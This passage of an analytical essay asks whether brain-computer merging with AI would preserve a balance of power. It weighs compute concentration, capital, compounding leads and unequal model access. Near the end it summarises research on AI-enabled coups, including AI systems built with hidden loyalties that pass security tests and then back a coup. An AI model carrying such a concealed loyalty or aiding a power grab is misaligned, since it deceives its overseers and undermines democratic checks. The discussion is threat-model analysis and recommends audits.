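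The same difference affects what happens when rich people keep saving. Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Patel, a podcaster, imagine a few people who own all the wells in a desert. Each gains by digging another well, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by more than the quantity rises, and together they earn less than before. Capital has behaved much like this so far, because machines needed workers. As people built up capital, it became less scarce and wages rose. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, puts wages at about 60% of income, even after the automation since the Industrial Revolution.

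Augmentation protects people's bargaining power only while human judgment is scarce and machines can't replace it. If a hospital has a thousand AI diagnosticians but still needs a doctor to catch their mistakes, a doctor whose implant makes her better at this can ask for more money, or refuse to work for a hospital that mistreats patients. Once another AI can catch the mistakes as well as she can with the implant, the hospital no longer needs her.

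Supporters of merging can answer that an augmented doctor includes an AI, so she improves whenever AI does. But a hospital can use the AI without the doctor, so she needs to add something to it. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI alone did better than the person alone.

### Same implant, a million times the compute

A simple formula gives a sense of how much resources could outweigh minds:

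output = h^a × k^(1−a)

Here h is a person's judgment, k is the compute they control, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much judgment matters. Doubling someone's judgment multiplies their output by 2^a.

Suppose Ana and Ben are equally augmented, but Ben has a million times Ana's compute. Their judgment cancels out, so Ben produces 1,000,000^(1−a) times as much as Ana. If a is 0.6, he produces about 250 times as much. If a is 0.1 because AI can do most of what judgment used to do, he produces about 250,000 times as much.

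| Weight of judgment (a) | Ben's output compared with Ana's | How much better Ana's judgment must be to match him |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 times | 5 times |
| 0.6 | 250 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.3 | 16,000 times | 100 trillion times |
| 0.1 | 250,000 times | 10^54 times |

An implant that made everyone's judgment ten times better would not change Ben's advantage. It would make Ana about four times as productive if a is 0.6, but only about 26% more productive if a is 0.1. So merging would help her most if judgment still counted for a lot.

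People like Ana can also work together. Under this formula, doubling both inputs doubles output, so 250 Anas could match Ben in the first case. In the second, they would need 250,000 and would have to agree on what to do.

The formula is only a rough guide, because it treats judgment and compute as exactly on the border between complements and substitutes. If they were useless without each other, like left and right shoes, Ben's extra compute would be worthless beyond what he could direct. If either could fully replace the other, so that output was h + k, he would produce about 500,000 times as much as Ana, assuming her judgment and compute counted equally. The formula also leaves out the possibility of Ben hiring clever people or Ana renting machines. Output also isn't the same as power, since the millionth AI-written letter to a senator achieves less than the first, and a judge's order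 can stop a very productive company.

Nobody knows the right value of a, which differs from task to task. One estimate for AI research comes from a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, used in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. A millionfold advantage in compute alone would then give only a 500-fold advantage in progress, which looks fairly good for people. But AI can also supply the labor, and AI labor runs on compute, so a lab with enough chips can increasingly buy both inputs.

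### Who has the compute

Gaps of nearly a millionfold exist. The world's chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents (a measure of AI compute based on a widely used Nvidia chip) by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute by then, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google alone had about a quarter.

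The companies that own chips often rent them to others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the main AI labs were using in December 2025:

| Lab | Compute used, in H100-equivalents | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
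| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve its roughly one billion users, and the rest for research and training. If everyone got an equal part of the first half, each user would have one chip for about 75 seconds a day. If 5,000 staff directed the second half, each would have more than 170 chips all day, about 200,000 times as much. (The staff number is an assumption, and employees can't use those chips for whatever they like.)

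Compute is divided just as unequally among countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. China has received about 10%, and all other countries 18%. Only three of the 60 or so largest AI data centers running or under construction in July 2026 were in China, according to Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*.

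The five labs together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so no firm is close to a monopoly. But OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the industry. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, two firms together start with a fifth of the world's compute. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples, they have about 80% of it within five years. Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable AI compute as early as 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. Either path would need enormous investment, and Epoch AI notes that spending on AI chips and data centers is already close to $1 trillion a year and may not keep growing.

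### What it costs to run an agent all day

Someone who merged with an AI would presumably want it working most of the time. If an agent wrote 50 tokens a second around the clock, and reread 20 tokens of instructions, files and earlier work for each one it wrote, it would process about 91 million tokens a day. At the average prices on OpenRouter in 2025, that would cost about $170 a day with a closed model or $21 with an open one. Token use varies a great deal between real agents, and the strongest models cost much more than average.

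Even the cheaper agent would cost about $7,600 a year, more than half of the world's average income per person. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, enough to run about 800,000 agents all year at the higher price. OpenAI pays less than retail, so it could run considerably more.

With AI, a small budget can still pay for some work that used to require experts with time to spare. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. But a government could pay for a thousand such attacks as easily as a hobbyist could pay for one.

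The cost of a given amount of AI work is also falling. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Chip rents still rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 because demand grew even faster. If costs fell tenfold, Ana would be much better off, since she could run ten agents for the price of one. But Ben could run ten million for the price of his million, so the ratio between them would stay the same.

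### Whether algorithms can replace hardware

The best hope for people without data centers is that ideas matter more than chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives this hope some support, writing that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were ahead of every rival, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, fewer than outsiders had assumed.

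At a realistic speed, that amount of training would take about 70 million hours on a single H100. OpenAI's reported cloud bill for 2025 implies a price of roughly $2 per chip-hour, so the training would cost about $140 million. Many startups have raised more than that, and almost any national government could afford it. A LessWrong user concluded in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that slowing the spread of AI by monitoring large computing clusters would be much harder than people had thought. Another user replied that Kaplan had said only "most," so the strongest Claude models may have needed more.

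Yet Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent, because researchers need compute to find out which algorithms work. OpenAI could have done a 10^26 FLOP training run in under two days with the chips it had at the end of 2025. Earlier work by Epoch AI found that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments rather than for the final training of its models. A rival with $140 million could copy the final training run, but would first have to learn the method.

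Good algorithms can also be worth more to whoever has more hardware, as Sutskever had noticed by 2016. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. If a small lab and a large lab both adopted the design on the same day, the gap between them would grow.

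Unlike chips, ideas spread as researchers publish papers and change jobs, and as users download open-weight models. Algorithms probably explain much of how Chinese labs stay within months of the leaders with about a tenth of the world's compute. The spread of ideas makes a lasting monopoly on knowledge unlikely, but people with more compute can still run more AIs.

### Why capital could matter more than ever

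Several writers argue that advanced AI will shift power from people who work to people who own capital. Laine made the case in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), where capital includes factories and data centers as well as money. Today wealthy investors have trouble turning money into talent, because brilliant people are hard to find and often want something other than money. If an AI can do their work, investors can rent as many copies as they can afford. Talented outsiders then lose their best way of gaining influence, and governments and companies have less reason to treat ordinary people well.

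Laine later added that many readers thought the essay was about inequality between rich and poor. His main worry was that society as a whole would have less incentive to care about people, while those already in power would become more effective and harder to remove.

If AI labor became cheap, people who had only their work to sell would lose their bargaining power, whoever ended up with the valuable assets. Some of the usual objections address only who those owners would be. The scarce things may be energy, chip factories or building permits, and today's rich may own the wrong ones. Owners can also lose everything. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a question on LessWrong, describes a future in which increasingly complex laws and finance dispossess some owners without violence. Both objections are good reasons to doubt that a savings account will make someone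 powerful in 2050.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extends the argument with an analogy to oil. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them educated and healthy, but one funded by oil can neglect them, and many do. Governments and companies that earned their money from AI would be tempted to do the same.

But oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it still is, with a state fund worth roughly $2 trillion. Its example suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive a change in where the money comes from. Many more countries lack such institutions, and AI could change much more of the economy than oil did.

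Supporters of merging can cite Drago and Laine, whose remedies include spreading AI that "differentially augments rather than automates humans". The series also calls for more democratic institutions and for defenses against AI catastrophes that don't require central control. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, a company with a privacy-preserving approach to AI, according to Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). An employer who earns more by replacing people than by augmenting them has no reason to choose augmentation, which weakens the first remedy.

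In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI rebels and no one plans a takeover. Economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over each role, that dependence weakens, and losses of influence in one area reinforce losses in the others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can lobby governments that no longer need income taxes.

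One objection is that people with loyal AIs would see this happening and resist. A linked AI might warn its user that a bill would weaken the courts, and help organize opposition. This is a real advantage of widespread augmentation. But Kulveit and colleagues describe competition in which each company or country falls behind if it keeps people involved for their own sake. A person can understand this process and still be unable to stop it alone.

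Trammell and Patel make the most precise argument, starting from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when labor and capital were complements, but will be right once robots and AI can do all work. Almost everything would then eventually belong to whoever was richest at the time of the change, or to their heirs.

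The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. American incomes score 0.42 before redistribution, and the highest income score on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63. American wealth scores 0.75, and shares in public companies score over 0.9, since 42% of Americans own none. If nearly all income came from capital, income would be at least as unequal as wealth, and probably far more so, because poorer people's main asset is often a house, which does little for an automated economy.

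Their argument depends on full automation. If even one important kind of work still needed people, wages for it could rise enormously as everything else became cheap, and workers' share of income might go up. People who think human judgment will remain necessary can accept the mathematics but reject the forecast. Musk can't easily reject it on those grounds, because he expects AI to exceed all human intelligence combined.

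The economist Brian Albrecht replied in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that he kept losing track of the argument because it mixes questions about how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, who earns higher returns and who really pays a tax. Wear matters particularly for compute, since a chip that is nearly worthless in five years is a poor basis for lasting family wealth unless its owner keeps buying new ones. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions that are false or even absurd. Perhaps the largest assumption in this debate is that AIs far more capable than people would keep respecting people's property.

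### Power that doesn't come from capital

The AI industry provides good evidence that success depends on more than capital. People who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company still owns very little of the hardware it uses. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. Meta, by contrast, owned more compute at the end of 2025 than OpenAI rented, but was still trying to catch up. Musk's xAI has agreed to rent out its entire Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. In these cases, talent seems to have attracted capital, and a company that had capital but lacked the right talent or customers agreed to rent out its compute.

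But this evidence comes from a period when human researchers were still scarce. AI now does a growing share of their work, so a founder in 2030 may have less to offer investors than Anthropic's founders did. The rivals also still depend on the owners of capital. Amazon and Google provide most of Anthropic's chips, and Musk's company can decide whether to renew Anthropic's lease.

In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed Altman, and he was back within five days. Hollywood's writers also won limits on studios' use of AI that year by striking for 148 days. Both groups succeeded because their employers couldn't replace them quickly, so strikes are a weak defense against a machine that can do the striker's job.

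Voting power doesn't depend on economic contribution. A retired person has the same vote as a factory owner, and a majority can tax a company or break it up. Trammell and Patel think redistribution could even become easier, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work. They also argue that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to make them. They compare a society that deliberately preserves its citizens' power to an office worker who goes to the gym because the job no longer provides exercise.

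Votes and laws need someone to enforce them. At present that means police officers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse an unlawful order. A ruler with a robotic army would not need their consent. So democratic power may depend less on whether citizens have implants than on whether machines can replace the people who carry out the state's orders.

### Spreading ownership directly

If ownership of compute decides who has power, governments could try to spread ownership itself. In a 2024 podcast interview, Altman floated one way to do this, which he called "universal basic compute". Everyone would get a share of an advanced model's compute to use, sell or give away.

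Dividing all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 equally among the world's people would give each person one H100 for about three and a half minutes a day, worth about $43 a year at $2 an hour. That share is nearly three times what an average ChatGPT user now gets, but not enough to run an agent all day. A country with Italy's population would have to pool everyone's share for about three weeks to train a model with 10^26 operations.

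Those numbers will grow as companies build more chips, and an equal division would disperse power even if each slice were small. But a family short of money would have good reason to sell its slice to a company, which could then rebuild its advantage with compute that everybody nominally owned. A ban on sales would prevent this but waste the slices of people who had no use for them. If the chips stayed in a company's data center, people would have only the company's promise of compute, and would need a court to enforce it if the company broke it.

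A government could also provide public compute by buying chips and letting researchers, small firms and public bodies use them. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 chips roughly comparable to H100s. OpenAI used about 320 times as much compute at the end of that year. Researchers can use a public system of that size to run university experiments or check a company's safety claims, but it is too small to offset the company's power. A much larger system might offset it, but the government would decide who could use it, which is safe only if citizens control the government.

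Shared equity would give people part ownership of the companies. In his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman proposed taxing large American companies 2.5% of their value each year, payable in shares to a fund that would make payments to every adult. This would spread the profits from AI even to people who never used it, but it would spread control only if citizens voted the shares themselves. If a fund manager voted the shares for them, that one official might have more influence over AI than any chief executive.

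Trammell and Patel favor a high and progressive tax on capital, and argue that only redistributing capital itself would keep power widely spread. They admit that this would be hard for one country to do alone. If capital earned 100% a year and investors put all the new capital into a country with lower taxes, that country would have twice as much capital as the other after one year. They also suggest helping small investors pool their money so they can earn the same returns as large ones, and making it easier for fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public.

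None of these proposals needs an implant. In the earlier formula, Ana and Ben are equally productive if they have equal compute and equal judgment, whatever the value of a. If they have equal implants but keep their unequal compute, Ben is 250 times as productive as Ana when a is 0.6, and 250,000 times when a is 0.1. Even if Ben's implant made his judgment ten times better than Ana's, equal compute would limit his advantage to a factor of four when a is 0.6, and to 26% when a is 0.1. Sharing ownership would thus remove most of the inequality in the world that Musk expects, where AI is far more capable than people.

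The proposals would need political power to pass, and the richest companies would have strong reason to oppose them. People have more of that power while employers and governments still depend on their work, which is a reason to act early. Merging faces the same opposition if it includes equal compute for everyone, and less only if it leaves ownership unchanged.

Supporters of merging can reasonably reply that even if millions of people owned shares in AI companies, they might understand so little of what the AIs were doing that managers, or the AIs themselves, would make all the real decisions. Small shareholders in large companies rarely control much today. A link to AI could give shareholders some control as well as income if it helped them follow and direct complicated work. It would be much less useful to people who had no legal claim on the machines.

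## Whether an early lead in augmentation lasts

Even if everyone owned an equal share of the world's compute, some people would get a close link to an AI years before others. Musk's argument depends on augmented people being similar in strength, so latecomers must be able to catch up. They can't if early users have a compounding lead, an advantage that produces further advantage and so stays the same size or grows.

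### When a lead compounds

A simple equation separates leads that grow from leads that fade:

dx/dt = r·x^φ

Here x is someone's ability, t is time, r sets the overall pace, and φ (phi) sets how much ability helps in gaining more of it. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, r·x^(φ−1). If φ is above 1, the leader has the higher percentage growth rate, so the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's widens. If φ is 1, both have the same rate and the ratio stays constant. If φ is below 1, the follower has the higher rate and the ratio shrinks toward equality.

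Suppose the follower starts with an ability of 1, the leader starts with 2, and r is 0.1 per year. If φ is 2, the leader is six times as able as the follower after four years, and the equation breaks down in the fifth year because it gives an infinite ability. If φ is one half, the leader is still 1.8 times as able after four years and 1.3 times as able after about 40. So even a lead that doesn't compound can last for much of a career.

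In all these cases the follower stays the same number of years behind, because both people move along the same curve. But the advantage this delay gives the leader varies. When φ is 1, someone with a two-year head start stays four times ahead if ability doubles every year. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found for AI time horizons, the same head start keeps them about 100 times ahead.

A user's power doesn't grow in proportion to their AI's benchmark results, though. An AI that can do tasks 100 times as long doesn't bring its user 100 times as many customers or votes. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI greatly increased the amount of code programmers wrote but had a much smaller effect on the software they released. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use did not increase.

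They attribute this to human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other. In a standard production formula with that elasticity and two inputs that are equally important at the start, multiplying AI effort by 100 while human effort stays the same raises output by only 26%. A huge lead in AI could therefore be a modest lead in practice until AI takes over the steps that people still do. The lead might then grow large quite suddenly.

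### How leads persist and how rivals close them

Better research is the most likely way for φ to exceed 1. A team with good augmentation could use it to build the next version sooner, and then use that version to build another. But later improvements may be harder to find, so φ exceeds 1 only if the team's ability grows faster than the difficulty.

An early leader can also use its greater ability to make money, and use the money to buy more compute. Less obviously, it can influence the rules. The first company with a safe implant will probably advise regulators on what "safe" means, and may recommend a standard that suits its own device. A leader can also deny others access by refusing to sell to them or by persuading a government to block them.

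During the Industrial Revolution, Britain tried to keep its technology from rivals by banning skilled textile workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. Samuel Slater left for the United States in 1789 anyway, having memorized the design of a cotton-spinning machine, and helped start the American textile industry. Leaks like this are one of the main ways leads erode. Another is open imitation, which is cheaper than invention because the imitator already knows the technology works.

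Later versions of a technology get cheaper, and later companies can choose a different method. Merge Labs, for example, is developing an ultrasound method and has no older implants to support. Further improvements can also stop helping. If people can consciously direct an AI at only about ten bits per second, as Zheng and Meister's estimate suggests, a link with ten times that capacity has little advantage over one that can just keep up with the user.

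Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, weighs these forces for nations in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). In the essay's basic model, AI lets a country invest its output in more labor, which produces more output, so growth keeps accelerating. Here φ equals 2, and the largest economy eventually produces almost all of the world's output.

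Trade weakens the argument because the other countries could form a trading bloc larger than the leader's economy. To outgrow them, the leader would need more than half of the world's output. According to the essay, the country that leads in AI could plausibly reach that share.

Copying is the more serious obstacle. In the 20th century, countries such as Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting technology that already existed. An AI company would also want to sell its services abroad. If an American AI taught workers in a German factory to build better robots, Germany would have the robots and some of the knowledge. The essay concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

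A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought leaks would become rare once AIs did the research, because no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join a company of AIs in a data center. This is a good reason to doubt that past rates of leakage will continue. The argument applies less to products, since a buyer can still take a robot apart, and rivals can train their own models on the answers a leader's AI gives to customers.

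The essay also considers a single company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and equipment. If that stock doubled every month for nine months, it would reach $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. Forethought had estimated elsewhere that such a doubling would take about a year at first, in which case the company would have less than $2 trillion when its monopoly ended. According to a later note, faster growth is more plausible than the essay originally suggested.

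### The debate over enhancement and inequality

Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, discuss the worry that elites would gain better minds on top of their existing advantages. They write that much depends on whether enhancements are expensive, like good schools, or cheap, like caffeine. The gap between more and less able people might even narrow, because the brains of the most able may already work close to their biological limit. They found tentative support for this in drug studies.

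The biological limit gives little reason to expect the same from a linked AI, which does most of its thinking outside the brain. Cost matters for a linked AI too, and Bostrom and Sandberg add that governments can affect it. Regulation can drive up prices and create black markets, while competition and subsidies can bring enhancements to people who couldn't otherwise afford them.

They also argue that most mental abilities aren't purely positional goods, whose value depends on other people not having them. A good memory is useful even if everyone has one, and a cleverer population may solve problems that affect everybody. They're right about human welfare, but the ability to resist domination is mostly positional, because a person who is ten times as strong as their neighbors keeps that advantage if everyone's strength doubles.

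In *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, Buchanan, Cole and Keohane (2009) argue that a powerful innovation creates opportunities for domination and exclusion when it reaches only some people. They imagine a majority of "enhanced cooperators" who work together in ways too complex for unenhanced people to take part in, which makes the unenhanced "the newly disabled". This can happen without anyone intending harm, since the enhanced people may simply prefer to work with one another.

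Buchanan and his two colleagues think philosophers have paid too little attention to innovations that reduce inequality. Cheap calculators help people who are bad at arithmetic, and phone cameras let citizens record what the police do. The camera is the better precedent for supporters of merging, because it gave ordinary people a check on officials. This was possible because phone cameras were cheap and nearly everyone had one. Buchanan and his colleagues propose a new international institution to help important innovations spread.

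Past technologies give some idea of how long augmentation might take to spread. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention, although newer technologies spread faster. Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that new technologies had been reaching poor countries with shorter and shorter delays, but that the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they used them had grown.

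AI has spread much faster than that, but intensity of use still varies between countries. For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written functions in the programming language Python. By December 2024, AI wrote about 30% of such functions by American contributors to the code-sharing site GitHub, 22% by Indian contributors and 12% by Chinese contributors. Many of the Chinese contributors also use a different site. India started late but caught up quickly. According to the Complexity Science Hub (2026), the Austrian institute where some of the researchers work, the American lead is shrinking.

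### The disadvantage of going first

Being early can also be a handicap. Noland Arbaugh got Neuralink's first implant, and Vance pointed out that this made it the company's worst. Some of the threads soon came loose. Someone who had waited two years would have had a better device and a more experienced surgical team.

Sparrow (2015) argues in *Enhancement and Obsolescence* that if enhancements improve as fast as phones do, each group of enhanced people will soon face competition from younger people with better ones. Today most people are at their most capable, compared with others, for perhaps 20 or 30 years. Sparrow thinks that period might shrink to two or three years in a person's early twenties, followed by decades of falling behind. He calls this an "enhanced rat race" and thinks it could be rational to prohibit some enhancements to avoid it.

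Sparrow doubts that people could always upgrade neural implants. Surgery causes scarring, and some implants may work well only if the brain learns to use them in childhood. A person who spends their savings on one upgrade may also never afford another, because the newest model stays about the same price even though any given feature tends to get cheaper.

Sparrow's argument is also a problem for Buchanan's proposal, because an institution that gave everybody the same implant would have to replace it with each new version to keep people equal.

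This makes Musk's proposal less likely to leave the first users permanently ruling everyone else. It does less to prevent lasting dominance by people who can afford every upgrade, or by the companies that sell the upgrades. For example, Neuralink could use what it learned from the loose threads in Arbaugh's implant in later devices, but Arbaugh still had the original implant.

Sparrow's argument also applies mainly to enhancements whose power comes from the device itself. Musk's implant would connect people to an AI on outside computers, and a company can update that AI without surgery. Someone with ten-year-old electrodes could then use the newest AI, though a little less conveniently than someone with new ones, so the lasting advantage would belong to whoever got the better AI.

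### Who gains most from the same AI

Experiments with AI on ordinary screens give some evidence about whether people become more equal when they all have the same AI. Most early studies, reviewed in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), found that weaker workers gained more. In one study of 5,172 customer-support agents, novices and less skilled agents resolved 30 to 34% more issues per hour with AI, while the most experienced agents gained little. In another, AI improved the work of weaker consultants at Boston Consulting Group by about 43%, compared with 17% for stronger ones.

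Cruces and colleagues ran a trial in which 1,174 adults in Argentina answered an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem. Without AI, people with more education scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than people with less. With AI, the difference fell to 0.14.

In the same results, people with less education and an AI scored about 0.69 standard deviations higher than people with more education and no AI. But when everyone then answered questions without AI, the less educated participants who had used it scored only about 0.17 standard deviations higher than similar people who hadn't. This kind of advantage mostly lasts while one person has the AI and the other doesn't.

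Other studies have found that AI widens gaps in performance. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan business owners an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The assistant had no clear effect on average sales and profits, but it made owners who had been doing badly do nearly 10% worse, and it may have made those who had been doing well do more than 15% better. The two groups differed in which advice they chose to follow, though they asked similar questions and got similar answers.

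The evidence from 2026 is also mixed, and how much people use AI is evidently a poor guide to how much they gain. According to the Complexity Science Hub, experienced programmers became more productive with AI, while programmers early in their careers had no significant benefit. Yet in the 2025 data of Daniotti and colleagues, AI wrote 41% of the code of people new to GitHub and 28% of the code of the most experienced. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an experiment in Alibaba's customer service, likewise found that the lowest-rated fifth of agents used AI about twice as much as the highest-rated fifth.

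In *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, Benzell and Myers (2025) list seven studies in which AI narrowed the gap between workers and three in which AI widened it. They explain these mixed results with a model in which a job has several tasks, and workers hand a task to AI only if it does the task better than they would.

Suppose a job consists of writing and judgment, and a worker's output is the square root of the product of the two skills. The stronger worker scores 4 in writing and 9 in judgment, and the weaker worker scores 1 and 4. AI can do the writing but not the judging.

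| AI's writing skill | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 36 | 12 | 18 | 6 |

The first useful AI helps only the weaker worker, so the gap in their output narrows. Once AI writes better than both, each improvement adds more to the output of the worker with better judgment, so the gap grows again, though the ratio between their outputs stays at 1.5 after its initial fall. The result also depends on whether the same people are good at both tasks. If the stronger worker had excellent judgment but wrote badly, AI would help that worker first and increase inequality from the start.

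This fits the Kenyan result, because the AI could give advice but the owner still had to judge which advice suited the business. It also means an experiment with last year's AI may not predict how a better one will affect the same workers.

Skill in using AI may be a separate source of inequality. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 179 students, mostly engineers, spent three days studying how language models work, either with ChatGPT or with ordinary resources. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained most from ChatGPT. The best predictor was skill at questioning the AI and checking its answers, though the students rated this skill themselves. Giving beginners an outline of what to study made their results less unequal, so some of this inequality may be easy to remove.

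Practice could also help early users keep a lead. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a 10% higher success rate in their conversations, and their choice of tasks and their country didn't explain the difference. In Axios's *America's next class war* (2026), Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, said the effect grew stronger the longer people had used Claude. Anthropic warned that the advantages of early adoption could become self-reinforcing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

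That warning goes beyond the evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may have been more sophisticated to begin with. Even if practice caused the whole difference, newcomers could get the same practice in six months. The lead would compound only if being better at using AI also made people learn faster or got them a better AI.

### Models that only some people can use

All these experiments gave participants the same AI, but in practice developers have a new model before their customers do, sometimes months earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, a seven-month delay amounts to about a fourfold difference in ability.

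The leading labs still have stronger models than the ones they sell. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It published the model's proofs but said it didn't plan to release a model that good at mathematics for several months.

Companies also release models in stages, with good reason, since testers can find dangerous flaws before a billion people have the model. But OpenAI alone decided who would have the best version of GPT-2 first. When it announced the model in February 2019, it published only a small version because it worried about misuse. It later gave selected partners the larger versions, and the public had to wait until November for the largest.

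Companies now release new models far more often than in 2019, so their customers may not have to wait as long for each one. But if AI is improving faster, a month's delay also leaves them further behind than it used to.

No outsider knows exactly how large the gap is now. Companies publish test results for the models they release but say little about their unreleased models. If a rule required them to report their strongest internal models to a regulator, the regulator could at least measure the gap.

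A company could connect every customer's brain implant to its public AI and its executives' implants to a model six months ahead. All of them would be augmented, but the customers couldn't tell from their own implants that anyone had something better.

### Using a temporary lead to seize power

Even a temporary lead in augmentation can have lasting effects. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group, or even one person, might use advanced AI to take over an established democracy.

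A leader could replace the soldiers and officials who can refuse unlawful orders with AI systems that obey only that leader. AI developers could also build secret loyalties into AI systems. A military robot with such a loyalty might pass every security test and then take part in a coup after the army deployed it.

The third route is exclusive access. Senior people in an AI company or a government might have sole use of systems that are better than humans at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and breaking into computers. They could use these systems to gain power until they could stage a coup. Rivals might be only months behind, but catching up wouldn't help them if the group already controlled the army and the courts.

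The American monopoly on nuclear weapons is a partial counterexample. It lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with help from spies, and the United States didn't use it to rule the world. But nuclear weapons are poorly suited to controlling a country from within, and American leaders depended on soldiers, voters and Congress, any of whom might have refused to go along.

Exclusive access to augmentation would carry some of the same danger. A general with an implant and a very capable AI could plan faster than an opponent with neither. But 100 augmented plotters would still need other people to guard buildings and arrest legislators, unless they had robots or AI systems to do that work, in which case they wouldn't need implants. Surgery also leaves physical evidence that investigators might find, while someone could use a secret model without leaving any.

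Secret loyalty carries over more fully. If many soldiers had linked AIs, the company that made the links could give all those AIs a hidden preference for one side. The soldiers might then refuse lawful orders, or accept unlawful ones, and believe the decision was their own. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties. To protect those soldiers, auditors would have to inspect both the AI and the implant's software.

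Supporters of merging can argue that giving everyone access is the best protection against exclusive access. The 2025 analysis partly supports this, since it recommends that AI projects share their most advanced systems with multiple stakeholders and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Bodies that can check a leader, such as a legislature's own staff, would then have the strongest models as well as the leader. A company could provide that access in days, whereas linking the whole population to AI would take years, and the lead would be most dangerous during those years.

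## Whether many augmented people would keep each other in check

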